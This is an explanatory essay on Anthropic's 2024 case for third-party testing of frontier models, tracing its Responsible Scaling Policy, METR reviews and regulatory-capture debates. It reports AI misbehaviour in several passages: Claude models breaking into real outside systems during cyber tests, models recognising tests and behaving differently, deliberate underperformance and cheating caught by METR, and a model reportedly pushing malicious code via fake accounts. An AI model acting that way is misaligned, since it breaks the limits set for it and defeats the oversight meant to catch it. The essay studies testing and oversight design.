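# Anthropic's 2024 argument for third-party testing of frontier AI models

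## What the essay argues and why Anthropic wrote it

Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude AI models, published the essay *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* on 25 March 2024. The essay called for a system in which trusted outsiders test the most powerful AI models or check the tests that developers run. Governments would fund and oversee the work, and the law would require a small number of the tests. Anthropic expected outside testing of some kind to become a legal condition for releasing a model widely. It also thought that nobody yet knew what the right tests were, and that building a prototype was the way to find out.

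The proposal covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which developers train with very large amounts of computation. Anthropic wanted to exclude the vast majority of AI systems. Britain and the United States already had bodies that could do some of the testing, the AI Safety Institutes (UK AISI and US AISI) that they had each announced in November 2023. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

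Anthropic also had its own policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as giving real help with biological weapons. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not get those safeguards ready in time.

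### The 2023 proposals

Anthropic had been working towards the essay for about a year. In April 2023, in *An AI Policy Tool for Today*, it asked Congress to raise NIST's funding for AI work by $15 million over that year's level, including $5 million NIST had already requested. Anthropic argued that regulators cannot hold a system to a safety threshold without a way to tell whether the system meets it, and that the field had no widely agreed methods for assessing AI risks comprehensively.

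In June, Anthropic followed with a much more demanding document, its *AI Accountability Policy Comment*. It was responding to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and had asked for views on how to hold AI developers to account. Anthropic recommended that the government require outside red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, before the release of any advanced model. Either a central body such as NIST or a range of independent researchers could do this. Anthropic also wanted a confidential government registry of large training runs. In *Charting a path to AI accountability*, a shorter public summary, it proposed a risk threshold. If a model exceeded the threshold and its safeguards fell short, deployment would stop and regulators would be notified. Anthropic cautioned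 that almost everyone with red-teaming skills worked inside private labs, so good outside teams had to exist before the law could require their use.

The 2024 essay is softer: Anthropic replaced compulsory red teaming before release with an expectation that some testing would "ultimately" be compulsory, after a period of practice runs, and left out the registry and the rule about stopping deployment. Anthropic wrote that if a test found that a model could speed up the making of a bioweapon, the company would change how it deployed the model, for instance by removing the ability or restricting it to customers whose identity it had checked, and would make sure the relevant agencies knew. It did not spell out any power for an outsider to block the release.

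### The argument step by step

Anthropic's case runs roughly like this:

1. Frontier models are general-purpose, so they do not fit rules written for a single sector or use.
2. Misuse of these models, or accidents with them, could do serious harm.
3. A major incident would provoke a hasty political reaction, and the resulting rules would be both stifling and ineffective.
4. Testing by developers themselves is not enough, because it rests on the decisions of single private companies.
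5. Most important industries, among them food, medicine, cars and aerospace, already work under safety standards and testing regimes.
6. So outsiders whom the public trusts should test the models of every frontier developer.

The point about sector rules describes the situation accurately. A bank's lending tool and a hospital's triage tool may run on the same model and inherit the same flaw, but neither the banking regulator nor the medical regulator is responsible for examining that model. How far this supports testing the model itself depends on the harm. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous no matter who builds on it, and testing the model on its own might reveal that danger. Discrimination and election interference, which Anthropic also gave as reasons for outside testing, depend much more on how people use the model. In 2023 Anthropic opposed making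 developers liable for all harms, arguing that they cannot reasonably foresee every use of such a general technology, and outside testers cannot foresee every use either.

Anthropic's claim about serious harm was openly speculative in 2024. Its examples were bioweapons, complex cyberattacks and models that slip vulnerabilities into the code they write. The evidence on biology, at least, was still unsettled two years later. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial left the matter ambiguous, partly because stronger models come out before such studies finish. The case for testing remains largely intact, because uncertainty about a possibly severe harm is a reason to test for it.

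The prediction of a backlash has the least support. Anthropic cited no example, and there are counterexamples. In 1937 a poisonous liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in the United States. Within a year Congress passed a law requiring drug makers to show that a new product was safe before selling it. That law is an ancestor of the regimes Anthropic held up as a model. Besides, a fear of bad rules later is a reason for any sensible rule now, so it gives no special support to outside testing.

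### Anthropic's own policy as a test case

The essay's argument depends mostly on the claim that self-testing is not enough. A developer that judges its own model has a financial interest in the result. Its policy also doesn't bind other developers, so a careless competitor can ignore it. The later history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is relevant to both problems.

In the essay, Anthropic described the RSP as a commitment "to deploy only models that pass our safety tests". Seven months later, in October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several lapses. It had finished a round of evaluations three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full capabilities, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of many attempts. In one domain, the tests did not establish the safety margin that the policy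 called for. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be minimal. That may well be true, but Anthropic was again assessing its own work. In the same update, it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had opened with a promise not to train or deploy a potentially catastrophic model without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and dropped the promise to pause as a unilateral commitment. It replaced that promise with a roadmap of public but non-binding safety goals and reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, with review by outside experts in certain circumstances. Anthropic said that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous,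 that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that one company could not meet the requirements at the higher levels alone.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped devise the idea of such policies in 2023 and led the rewriting at Anthropic, thought the new version was better. He argued that the old one based its requirements on what would make the risk low, without considering whether a company could meet them. Protecting a model from theft by state-backed hackers might have meant stopping development for years, and some competitors would have treated a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He preferred goals that were ambitious but achievable. He also said that under the old rules, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have been extremely damaging to the business, and that he felt enormous pressure to find that it had not. He did not think Anthropic had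 made unreasonable calls.

That admission from inside the company is probably the strongest evidence for the essay's fourth premise. Karnofsky's remedy was to separate the finding from the penalty so that staff could describe the risk honestly, while the 2024 essay proposed having a third party make the finding. Version 3.0 also moves slightly towards the essay's proposal by providing for outside reviewers, although Anthropic appoints them. According to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, has had to approve the choice since April 2026.

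Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly and did not think it should pause just because it had once said it would. But he said it had broken promises that people had relied on. Employees had presented the policy as binding when critics doubted it, and the company had benefited from that impression. He argued that outsiders should now read an AI company's "commitments" as statements of intent, and that trust between companies, or between companies and governments, would be harder to build. Karnofsky answered that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. Earlier versions also contained an exception for cases where a competitor had gone ahead without equivalent safeguards.

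The argument about self-testing hardly depends on which of them is right. A company wrote a rule, came to think it unreasonable and replaced it, and no outsider had the power to object. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, most of them minor revisions. It is much less clear that outside testers would have done better. Anthropic rewrote the rule partly because it thought the science of evaluation could not definitively establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. An independent body would have less reason to interpret an unclear result in the developer's favour, but it would face the same uncertainty.

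Some restraint is still voluntary. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. But the company chose the length of the delay, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking Congress for binding rules at the same time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) named testing and auditing among five principles for a law on frontier AI.

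### Food, medicine, cars and aircraft

The comparison with other industries is a good reply to anyone who finds outside testing an outlandish imposition, because the same reasons for it apply to AI. People who take a drug or board an aeroplane cannot judge its safety themselves, sellers have reasons to be optimistic, and common rules stop careful firms from losing out to careless ones.

The comparison with cars and drugs is weaker evidence that a testing regime for AI would succeed. A crash test specifies a speed, a barrier and a limit on the forces that act on the dummy, and a drug trial specifies a group of patients and an outcome. No comparable standard existed for frontier models in 2024, as Anthropic acknowledged when it wrote that choosing standards would take years of iteration. Frontier models fall outside existing sector rules because they have no single intended use, which makes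 it hard to define a pass. They also change faster than cars, which stay much the same for years after a crash test. Newer models have already overtaken Anthropic's laboratory trial.

The precedents also involve less outside testing than the comparison suggests. Drug companies run their own clinical trials, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results. American carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal standards, and the regulator checks some of the cars afterwards. So the comparison supports public standards and outside checking at least as well as it supports outside testing. Anthropic's proposal has room for both. Karnofsky leaned towards outside checking in 2026, when he said that if governments had the will, he would want a law inspired by the FDA that required a developer to make the case that its risks are low.

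A reader who accepts all five premises still needs a reason to prefer testing to other remedies, such as laws that make developers liable for harm, license them, or require them to publish their safety plans. Anthropic's reasons were mostly practical: testing would help with present problems, build the government expertise that stricter rules would later need, and produce the information that any other policy depends on. This seems a decent argument for testing early. It does not show that testing would be sufficient, and Anthropic did not claim that it would be, calling it a "key ingredient".

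### "Minimal viable policy" and the first reaction

Anthropic called for a "minimal viable policy", a play on the start-up term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. It reasoned that regulation burdens both the agency that enforces it and the company that has to comply, and that rules are hard to remove once a legislature has passed them. Under its proposal, the law would require specific tests only where companies had poor incentives to police themselves and the gain in public safety outweighed the burden. Anthropic also thought a small set of tests would lower the risk of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

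Starting small is reasonable if legislators can add to the rules as models become more dangerous. US legislators had done little of this by February 2026, when Anthropic complained that government action had been slow and that discussion of safety had yet to gain traction at the federal level. Anthropic worried in the essay that rules would accumulate, but the difficulty at the federal level has been getting any rules at all.

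Mowshowitz responded within days of publication in *AI #57* (2024). He liked the case for outside testing and accepted that a third-party system is harder to capture than a consortium run by industry, but he objected to the caution in the essay's second half, which discusses wider policy. Anthropic had written there that the open release of frontier models "may be hard to reconcile" with safety in future, and that anyone who published the weights (trained parameters) of a dangerous model would need to make it resist retraining for harmful ends. Mowshowitz replied that this cannot be done, since every experiment so far had shown that people with the weights could quickly remove such protections. Anthropic had partly conceded the point in a footnote on how easily a third party can retrain an openly released model.

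He concluded that Anthropic seemed to want safety measures only where they did not interfere much with business. He wrote that outside evaluation was a fine start, but "less than the least you could do" to prevent everyone from dying. That is a little unfair, because Anthropic called for some compulsory tests in the essay and accepted that safeguards on release would be "inherently very costly". His criticism fits better as a comment on how far Anthropic had moved from its position in June 2023, when it wanted outside red teaming to be a precondition of release.

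## How the proposed tests would work and where they can fail

In the process Anthropic described in 2024, the few compulsory tests it wanted would come fairly late. First, industry, government and academic researchers would agree on what a safety test for an AI model should cover. Companies would then do practice runs, sometimes with an outside observer, to find out whether the tests work, whether a company can feasibly run them and whether a third party can confirm the results. Anthropic offered its Responsible Scaling Policy as one prototype.

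Testing would have two stages. The company would first run a fast, automated scan of its own model for many possible dangers. Many false alarms would be acceptable, because a danger the scan missed would not get a second test. If the scan flagged something, a slower and more thorough test would follow, probably led by human experts. Much of their work would be elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do so that the test does not understate its abilities.

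If the thorough test confirms the danger, the company changes how it releases the model. It could remove the dangerous ability or check customers' identities. Anthropic also mentioned classifiers, which detect and block attempts at misuse, and contracts that forbid customers to retrain the model for a particular harmful purpose.

The design's obvious weakness is that the developer runs the scan that decides whether anyone else examines a model closely. Anthropic wanted outside testing because it thought self-testing was insufficient, but under this design a model whose dangers the developer's scan missed would never reach the thorough test. This could happen without bad faith, as Anthropic's own tests left out basic elicitation techniques during its first year under its policy. The essay offers a partial remedy by having third parties also "audit company testing procedures". An auditor could,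 for instance, give the thorough test to a random sample of the models that passed the scan to estimate how many dangers the scan misses.

Anthropic also tied compulsory testing to wide release, which leaves out models that a company uses only internally. In July 2026 these included Anthropic's most capable model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has however assessed internal use. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined the risk that AI agents working inside those companies would act against their developers' intentions. The assessment covered one month rather than a single model launch.

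### Who would test what

Anthropic expected many kinds of organisation to run tests. Private companies could build tests under contract, as the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific had done for Anthropic, or carry out legally required tests, as accounting firms do with audits. Universities, where many researchers already had free or subsidised access to models, could run their own programmes, some under government supervision. Governments would carry out a small number of compulsory tests. Companies pay the accounting firms that audit them, so a similar system for AI would need rules on evaluators' independence.

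National security came first because only certain governments have the classified knowledge needed to answer some questions about whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a network. Anthropic thought that companies and universities could develop the vast majority of the other tests. Starting with national security is sensible, since the possible harms are severe and ordinary contractors can't supply that classified knowledge. This approach helps much less with discrimination or election interference, where such knowledge is of little use and people disagree about what counts as a failure.

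### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that developers produce 1,000 model versions, 100 of them dangerous. The quick scan flags 95% of the dangerous versions and 30% of the safe ones, so 365 versions go on to the thorough test, 95 dangerous and 270 safe. The thorough test confirms 80% of those dangerous versions and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones, so it catches 76 dangerous versions and raises 27 false alarms.

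If experts instead tested all 1,000 versions thoroughly, they would catch 80 dangerous ones, with 90 false alarms. Using the quick scan first avoids 635 expensive tests and 63 false alarms but misses four more dangerous versions. That seems worthwhile, though it might not be if those four posed bioweapons risks.

| Illustrative case | Thorough tests | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False alarms |
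|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages, working as planned | 365 | 76 | 24 | 27 |
| Thorough test for every version | 1,000 | 80 | 20 | 90 |
| Two stages, weak elicitation (60%, then 50%) | 330 | 30 | 70 | 27 |
| Two stages, 40 dangerous versions recognise the tests | 339 | about 47 | about 53 | 27 |

The arithmetic assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If the harmless versions that the scan wrongly flags are the same ones that mislead the experts, there could be as many as 90 false alarms, and the expected reduction in false alarms would disappear. The result also depends on how many versions are dangerous. With only 10 dangerous versions in 1,000, the same two stages would catch about eight of them and raise about 30 false alarms, so most of the versions that failed would be harmless.

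Anthropic has since used a two-stage screen to search records of its models' behaviour, though not to certify a model for release. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet while they believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts to find the incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that turned out, in August, to contain a fourth incident.

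Anthropic then expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The original search had failed because it left out relevant material, so a more sensitive detector would not have helped. Anthropic noticed the gap while gathering transcripts to share with METR, which slightly supports the case for outside scrutiny. The closer review also departed from the 2024 design by using Claude instead of human experts, who could not feasibly have read 9.2 million transcripts.

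### Weak elicitation and models that recognise tests

One reason detection rates can fall is that testers may lack the time, skill or tools to draw out what a model can do. In the table's third row, the scan finds only 60% of the dangerous versions and the experts confirm only half of those, so 70 get through. Better prompts, more attempts and extra training can bring the rates back up, but they take more resources.

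A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. The last row shows what would happen if 40 of the 100 dangerous versions did this and passed for safe ones. Even if the experts tested all 1,000 versions, they would still miss about 48 dangerous ones, and running the same test again would barely help because the model would recognise it again. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were in a test.

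Both problems are hard to see from outside. When the tests work as planned, 103 versions fail, but with weak elicitation only 57 do. An official who sees only the totals might conclude that models had become safer.

Testers have some defences. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it had another AI review the model's written reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that this review helped METR judge such behaviour unlikely and caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Both defences need the developer's cooperation, and METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

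### Cheap tests and accurate tests

Anthropic saw a trade-off between how easy a test is to run and how accurately it measures safety. A regime that relies on easy but inaccurate tests achieves little, while one that requires accurate but difficult tests drives out smaller developers because only companies with plenty of money can run them. The two-stage design eases this conflict by giving everyone the cheap test and reserving the expensive one for doubtful cases.

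A quick test only works while it can still tell models apart. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before, and METR could not establish a limit without more tasks that were hard enough. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on general trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

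The quick biology tests have a similar problem, since Anthropic's models now pass most of them. If a scan flags every frontier model, all 1,000 versions in the worked example go to the experts and the scan saves nothing. The expensive tests can also be inconclusive. Anthropic's laboratory trial took a long time and gave ambiguous results. The trade-off is therefore probably harsher than Anthropic described in 2024, because even an expensive test of a frontier model may not give a clear answer.

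### Why open-weight models need a different test

A pass means less for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and retrain. A tester can examine a closed model together with its filters and customer checks, and the company can later tighten these or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the filters or retrain the model on data that brings out a dangerous ability. Such retraining in effect creates a new version that no official tester has seen. A useful test therefore has to include a serious attempt at harmful retraining, with roughly the money and skill a real attacker might have. Even then, better retraining methods may appear after the release.

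Anthropic thought the vast majority of AI systems, perhaps all that existed in 2024, were safe to release openly. Its conditions concerned future models capable of serious misuse. A developer releasing such a model's weights would have to train it to refuse the misuse and make it resist retraining. Anthropic also wanted experiments with advance disclosure, much as security researchers warn others before they publish a software flaw. It added that any restriction would depend on broad agreement about which misuses are unacceptable.

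If Mowshowitz is right that nobody can make a model resist retraining, these conditions amount to a ban on openly releasing any model that testers find dangerous. Such a ban would suit Anthropic, which mostly sells access to closed models. The company acknowledged this conflict of interest, writing that it was "not an impartial actor here" and lacked the legitimacy to decide what should be acceptable. It wanted trusted third parties to define a narrow set of serious misuses and test open and closed models alike for them. The conflict is a good reason to let someone else set the threshold, though the technical difference between open and closed models is still real.

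### How much the testers get to see

Anthropic also posted the essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. A commenter there asked why it used the term "testing" when most people discussing the subject said "auditing", and noted that it did not address how much access testers should have. The commenter would have liked Anthropic to promise to share its methods, documentation and data with auditors, or to work on secure ways of giving them "grey- and white-box access". A tester with black-box access can only send prompts to a model and read its answers. White-box access includes the model's parameters and internal computations, and grey-box access is somewhere between the two.

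The complaint about the word seems minor, because Anthropic did assign third parties to audit companies' procedures. The complaint about access is much more serious, because a tester who cannot retrain a model or read its reasoning has fewer ways to uncover a hidden ability, and the result in the worked example depends on the detection rates.

The issue came up again in late 2024, in an online discussion of Anthropic's safety policy. When someone suggested that Anthropic could commit to strong outside auditing, one of its employees replied that he knew of no third party able to do it, and that it felt to him like a "fabricated option". He added that METR itself had disclaimed the role. A critic answered that METR had been keen to try, but had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and without enough access for a proper evaluation, and that Anthropic could offer better terms. Someone from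 METR then wrote that the organization was short of staff and could not promise thorough evaluations at short notice, but that the companies' willingness to share access and information was the bigger bottleneck.

Later events mostly support METR's position. Within a year, METR was doing deeper work on Anthropic's models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. A staff survey was too small and too coarse to show much, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

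Testers' access before a release has remained more limited. In September 2026, METR had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 with the model's reasoning visible (METR, 2026). It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary.

The terms improved considerably in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that six METR staff had moved into Anthropic's offices and that Anthropic had given up any veto over what they publish. The company kept the right to redact certain sensitive findings. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*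 (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, cautions that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

### What METR concluded in October and November 2026

The most informative outside check on Anthropic's safety claims came from METR five days after that announcement, although METR had taken on the work under the older terms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had assessed the risk that its models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. Anthropic rated this risk as low, up from very low in its previous report. It argued that the models probably lacked strong abilities to do harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably contain much of the remaining danger. The limitations it listed included the possibility that its models might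 recognise tests more often than it believed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process.

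METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

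This result is uncomfortable for a testing regime because the reassurance depends largely on what the models cannot yet do, and it will weaken as they improve. In June, METR's quick tests had already failed to find the upper limit of one model's capabilities. The remaining evidence concerns the models' intentions and the company's safeguards, and METR found that evidence inadequate.

A review with deeper access had similarly mixed findings in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had written publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it considered a factor above two plausible, as Brinsa recounted in *Twice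 as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. Someone who read only the public report would have been more confident than Anthropic was that the factor was below two.

The public still sees much less than METR does. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That worry is legitimate, especially for a company that wants the whole industry to slow down, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's choice among them.

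In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published in September, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies' safety claims are too vague to check and the field has no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra, who works at METR, wants outside evaluators to investigate open questions and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Other scientists could then form their own views and distinguish rigorous evaluators from those too friendly to the company. So far, they can only partly do this for METR's findings on the speed of Anthropic's research.

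## Whether required testing would favour large companies

An evaluator who is too friendly to the company is one kind of regulatory capture. Another is a rule that established firms can easily afford and newcomers cannot. Anthropic could have gained from either, because it was already one of the few companies training frontier models when it called for outside testing. In the 2024 essay, Anthropic argued that such testing would make capture less likely:

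1. A rich and determined company can capture any form of policy.
2. Outside testing builds knowledge that the large companies do not control, so governments need not take a company's word for what its models can do.
3. If the law requires only a few tests, and only of the models that take the most computation to train, it spares small companies.
4. Consortia run by industry might favour rules that cost companies of every size a lot to comply with, and large companies can bear those costs more easily.

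Rich companies can capture policy, and Anthropic admitted that some of its own ideas about open-weight models were prone to this. The main argument for exempting small companies is that the same testing cost takes a larger share of their revenue. A hypothetical outside evaluation costing $5 million a year would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million, but 0.1% for one that earns $5 billion. Exempting the smaller company would remove that burden, but then nobody would have to check its model, however dangerous it was.

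The claim that outside testing gives governments independent knowledge is the weak step in the argument, because a tester outside a company can still depend on that company for money, staff or standards.

### Whether outside testers stay independent

Anthropic's comparison with accounting firms is only partly encouraging. One of these firms, Arthur Andersen, approved the energy company Enron's books while earning more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress set up a public board to inspect audit firms and restricted the consulting they could sell to audit clients, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

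There is good evidence that this arrangement matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less.

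Lenient AI testing would be harder to correct through a second inspection. A second inspector can check the first one's work by measuring the same chimney, but a lenient AI evaluator would be difficult to catch without settled methods for testing a model.

Independent funding would not fully protect auditors from industry influence either. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues reported an expert's worry that auditors go to the same events as people from industry and may absorb their outlook. Close access to a company creates a similar risk. METR's staff, for example, now have such access inside Anthropic's offices.

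Companies can also shape the standards that testers apply. Experts told Wei and colleagues that voluntary policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, help set the agenda for regulation. This can be reasonable, since regulators need a starting point and the companies know their models best. But a tester who measures a company against standards the company largely wrote gives the government little independent knowledge.

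### What the critics feared

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They asked which outcomes would count as regulatory capture and how companies were trying to bring them about.

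The most common answer to the second question was agenda-setting, which came up in 15 interviews. Examples included steering discussion towards certain risks and arguing that regulation would make America lose its race with China. Direct advocacy, such as lobbying, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in nine. Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured.

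Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of those said barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars. Their answers count against Anthropic's suggestion that industry consortia would favour costly rules. One interviewee, a congressional staffer, said trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

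The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before any such regulation was in force. Some of the reasoning is also out of date. One interviewee thought AI developers were not yet using regulation to keep out competitors, because they had not successfully commercialised their products, but by 2026 the leading developers had a great deal of revenue to protect.

In October 2025, David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied a week later that SB 53, the California transparency law Anthropic had backed, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them would make no sense.

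The exemption is a good answer. The point about customers is weaker because it applies to start-ups that build products on Claude but not to those that compete with Anthropic by training rival models.

The accusation is harder to dismiss when it concerns large rivals. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that big companies may want the law to codify what they already do, which spares them new costs and forces competitors to catch up. Anthropic's 2026 proposal would require published safety frameworks, reports on each major model, and risk reports at least every six months with outside review. Anthropic already did most of this, so it would have less to change than a rival that publishes little. The requirements may still be good policy, and experience shows that a company can meet them.

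### How much compulsion Anthropic asked for

Other critics thought Anthropic asked for too little, as Mowshowitz had when the essay came out. Anthropic's conduct over California's SB 1047 gave them more to criticise. The 2024 bill would have required developers whose models cost more than $100 million to train to adopt safety plans that met certain standards. The state could have sued them for falling short even if no harm had occurred.

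Anthropic (2024) told the legislature in July that it would support the bill only with substantial changes. Under its proposal, companies would have to publish a safety plan but could decide what it contained. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company had no plan, did not follow its plan, lied about it or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, the quality of the plan would help determine whether the company was liable. Anthropic also wanted to remove the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, from the bill, arguing that its vague mandate could harm start-ups and independent developers as well as frontier companies.

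Anthropic's letter on SB-1047 favoured deterrence through liability over enforcement before harm, because best practice did not yet exist and the state might well enforce the wrong things. That was a fair concern in 2024, but liability is a poor deterrent for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and it does nothing for people who have already died. The letter is also in tension with the essay Anthropic had published four months earlier, in which it wanted governments to build up their capacity to oversee tests. A commenter on *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found the preference for deterrence "particularly concerning".

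Anthropic did not mention audits in its July letter, although an analysis for the California Assembly had proposed requiring them from 2028. In August, after legislators had removed the proposed regulator from the bill and narrowed enforcement, Anthropic (2024) objected that another state agency could still issue binding requirements for private auditors. It also noted that the audits were compulsory, though companies would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations. Anthropic still thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

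In March 2025, Anthropic advised the White House to keep the US AI Safety Institute and strengthen its ability to test models for national security risks, but did not ask for the tests to be compulsory. The company then backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. An earlier version of California's law, SB 53, included independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed them in response to opposition, according to a later analysis for the California Assembly.

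The large change came in June 2026, when Amodei called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for compulsory third-party testing of models above a computing threshold and for a government power to block or reverse their release. He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. He welcomed the Trump administration's executive order on AI as a small step in this direction.

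Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so early laws might have required pointless work and missed the real dangers. He had seen this with Anthropic's own policy, where requirements that mattered little could take up most of the compliance effort. Transparency was a way to gather evidence first. Then Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that frontier models posed serious risks to cybersecurity, and Amodei concluded that it was time for binding rules.

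This explains reasonably well why rules on cybersecurity became easier to write. It is less convincing as a history of Anthropic's views, because the company had asked for compulsory outside red teaming in June 2023, when the evidence was much weaker. Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow", so part of his proposal still rests on a forecast. He also said that policymakers had become more receptive, which probably explains much of the change. He wrote that transparency laws and similar measures were not enough but "have felt like all that was possible".

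### The Advanced AI Framework

Alongside the essay, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, which is in effect a fairly detailed reply to the worry about regulatory capture. Its obligations would apply to developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This largely meets the objection about start-ups, since even a company with $200 million in AI revenue and a $400 million research budget would be exempt.

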